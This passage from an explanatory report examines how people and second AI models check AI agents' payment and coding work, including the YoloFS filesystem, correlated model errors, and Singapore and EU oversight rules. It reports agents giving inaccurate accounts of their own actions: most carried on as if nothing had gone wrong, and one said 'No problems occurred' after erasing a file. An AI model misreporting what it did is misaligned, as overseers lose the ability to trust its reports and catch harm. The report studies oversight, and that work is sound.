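The earlier evidence about payments suggested four reasons checkers miss errors: they are overworked, they check a form without judging its content, they rely on the maker, or they share the maker's misreading. The evidence that people who approve agents' work are overworked comes mainly from reports and users' own explanations. The coding and web studies did not vary the number of requests, so they do not show how quickly scrutiny declines as requests accumulate.

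The evidence is strongest that people check form without judging content. In the coding study, people confirmed that the program ran and that the check passed, but didn't test whether the program did what the task required. In the web studies, participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites similar behaviour among experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A bank checker who matches the account number but skips the amount would be making a similar mistake.

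There is less direct evidence that people check less because an agent has a good record. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, and some said they stopped looking closely once the system had done well. In the aquarium task, one participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." These remarks fit the Berlin experiments, in which second inspectors checked less when their partner had been reliable.

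But the coding agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, and participants plainly saw two of those failures. They still missed most of the hidden defects, so trust built up over a long run of success can't be the main reason. An agent that gets 999 payments in 1,000 right may make people rely on it much more, but that prediction is based on the Berlin experiments, not on these studies.

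The closest example of a shared misreading also comes from the aquarium task. The agent assumed the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The rest may never have thought about residency, so an answer based on the wrong price would have looked complete to them.

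Somebody recognised each kind of hidden coding defect, so these experiments can't show what happens when no reviewer recognises an error, as in the Revlon case. They also didn't have a second person review the same work after the first, so they provide no evidence about social loafing or about whether a senior approver would catch what the checker missed. For those questions, the only available comparisons for an agent's payments are the payment cases and the experiments on human pairs.

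Mitchell and colleagues argue that when software does people's work for them, they lose the skills they need to oversee it over time. An approver who never enters a payment herself has few chances to learn what FRONT and FUND do. Their position paper draws on research about other kinds of automation, so the danger is plausible for payment staff, but the paper doesn't measure it.

### Using a second AI model as the checker

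If people struggle to review an agent's work, a bank might use another AI model to review it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally. They also describe an IBM proposal to run separate monitoring agents, so that people need not depend on the main agent's reports about itself.

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two copies of one model are like two employees with the same training and manual, and models from different developers may have learned from much of the same material. So agreement between two models is weak evidence that the work is correct until somebody has tested how often they make the same mistakes.

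Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 payments with known errors, and each model misses 100. If 60 of the errors they miss are the same, the second model catches only 40 of the 100 errors that got past the first. An equally accurate model whose mistakes were independent of the first model's would catch about 90.

Such a test is easier to run on models than on people. Models don't tire, so a bank can run two of them on the same thousands of test payments, and repeat the test whenever a developer changes one. It can also hide the first model's answer from the second, which the Sydney nurses seldom managed with each other. But if a human approver reads the models' verdicts before looking at the payment, her check is no longer independent of theirs.

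The information available to the reviewing model may matter as much as the choice of model. In 68% of the file reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported that "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These agents had access to the commands they had given but had no reliable account of what those commands had done.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes back from the real files, shows the agent what each command has altered, and lets it undo the change. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. They were checking their own work, which would normally be the least independent kind of review, but they had evidence of what their commands had changed.

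In the other three tasks, the agents treated the harmful changes as consistent with the goal. YoloFS still held the changes until the user accepted or rejected them, which gave the user a chance to catch harm the agent could not recognise. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. YoloFS's own designers ran these tests, and 11 harmful tasks are too few to estimate a catch rate reliably.

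For payments, the equivalent would be comparing the amount about to leave the bank with the amount expected, which could have stopped the Revlon wires. The agent, a second model or a person could do this before the bank releases the payment.

### What a human approver can still contribute

Participants in the coding experiment missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects, but without review all 71 would have gone through. Catching 39% of errors is a good reason to keep human review when one error can cost millions, provided that nobody removes a better control because a person has signed off.

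Having a second person approve the agent's payments also preserves the original protection against fraud. An employee who can both instruct an agent and approve its payments controls the whole transaction, even though two user names appear on the record. The agent can't provide this protection because it may carry out a dishonest instruction just as it would an honest one.

The Business Times article argues that a bank may still need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, as long as the bank can explain what risk the checkpoint controls. A named approver gives customers and regulators someone to question. But Dissanayake and colleagues warn that a person can keep formal responsibility without understanding the work well enough to exercise it. The bank could then hold someone responsible for a mistaken payment, but the approval would not have made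 the mistake less likely.

People also know things about their intentions that they have not told the agent. The family in the aquarium task would know where it lived. A treasurer may know that his company is disputing an invoice, or that he has already promised to pay the supplier in two instalments. An agent that had seen the invoice but not those conversations could prepare a payment that matched every document but that the treasurer did not want to make.

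Users sometimes work out what they want only after they see a result. In the web studies, participants added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, or changed the format they had asked for. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five were probably enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue from such cases that user review will remain important even as models improve, because there is no fixed answer for the agent to find.

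This argument is weaker for most payments. If a company owes $2,400,000, paying five-sixths of it is not good enough, and software can compare the payment with the debt. The argument is stronger for decisions such as which supplier to pay first when cash is short, or whether to hold back a disputed sum. A bank or company could therefore ask people to approve those decisions and leave routine matching to software.

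### What the rules ask of approvers

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), adopted guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The requirements on oversight and risk-management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle follow a year later. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes human oversight as one of the life-cycle controls in the November 2025 draft. If MAS kept it there, banks have until October 2028 to comply with the human oversight requirements.

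MAS has also published a more specific proposal for agents, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Fintech News Singapore reports that it covers agents that initiate payments, and sets out how a bank can authorise an action, call for human review and record the decision before the agent acts. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* says the checks cover the agent's identity, permissions and risk limits, and lists HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa among the eight companies that helped develop SAFR. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

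Another Singapore agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, has a general framework for agents that includes four triggers for human approval. Bengio and colleagues list them: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Every released Fedwire payment is final, so a bank that followed the second trigger literally would send every wire to an approver and could soon cause approval fatigue. It would do better to combine the triggers, for example by asking for approval when a payment is both irreversible and unusual for the client.

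Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by stopping them and by disregarding, overriding or reversing their output. It covers only high-risk systems, so it would not automatically apply to every agent that prepares payments. An amendment has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

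Article 14 also contains a four-eyes rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so a second signature alone isn't enough. But the rule doesn't specify what each person should examine, and two people who separately compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested name may still make the same mistake.
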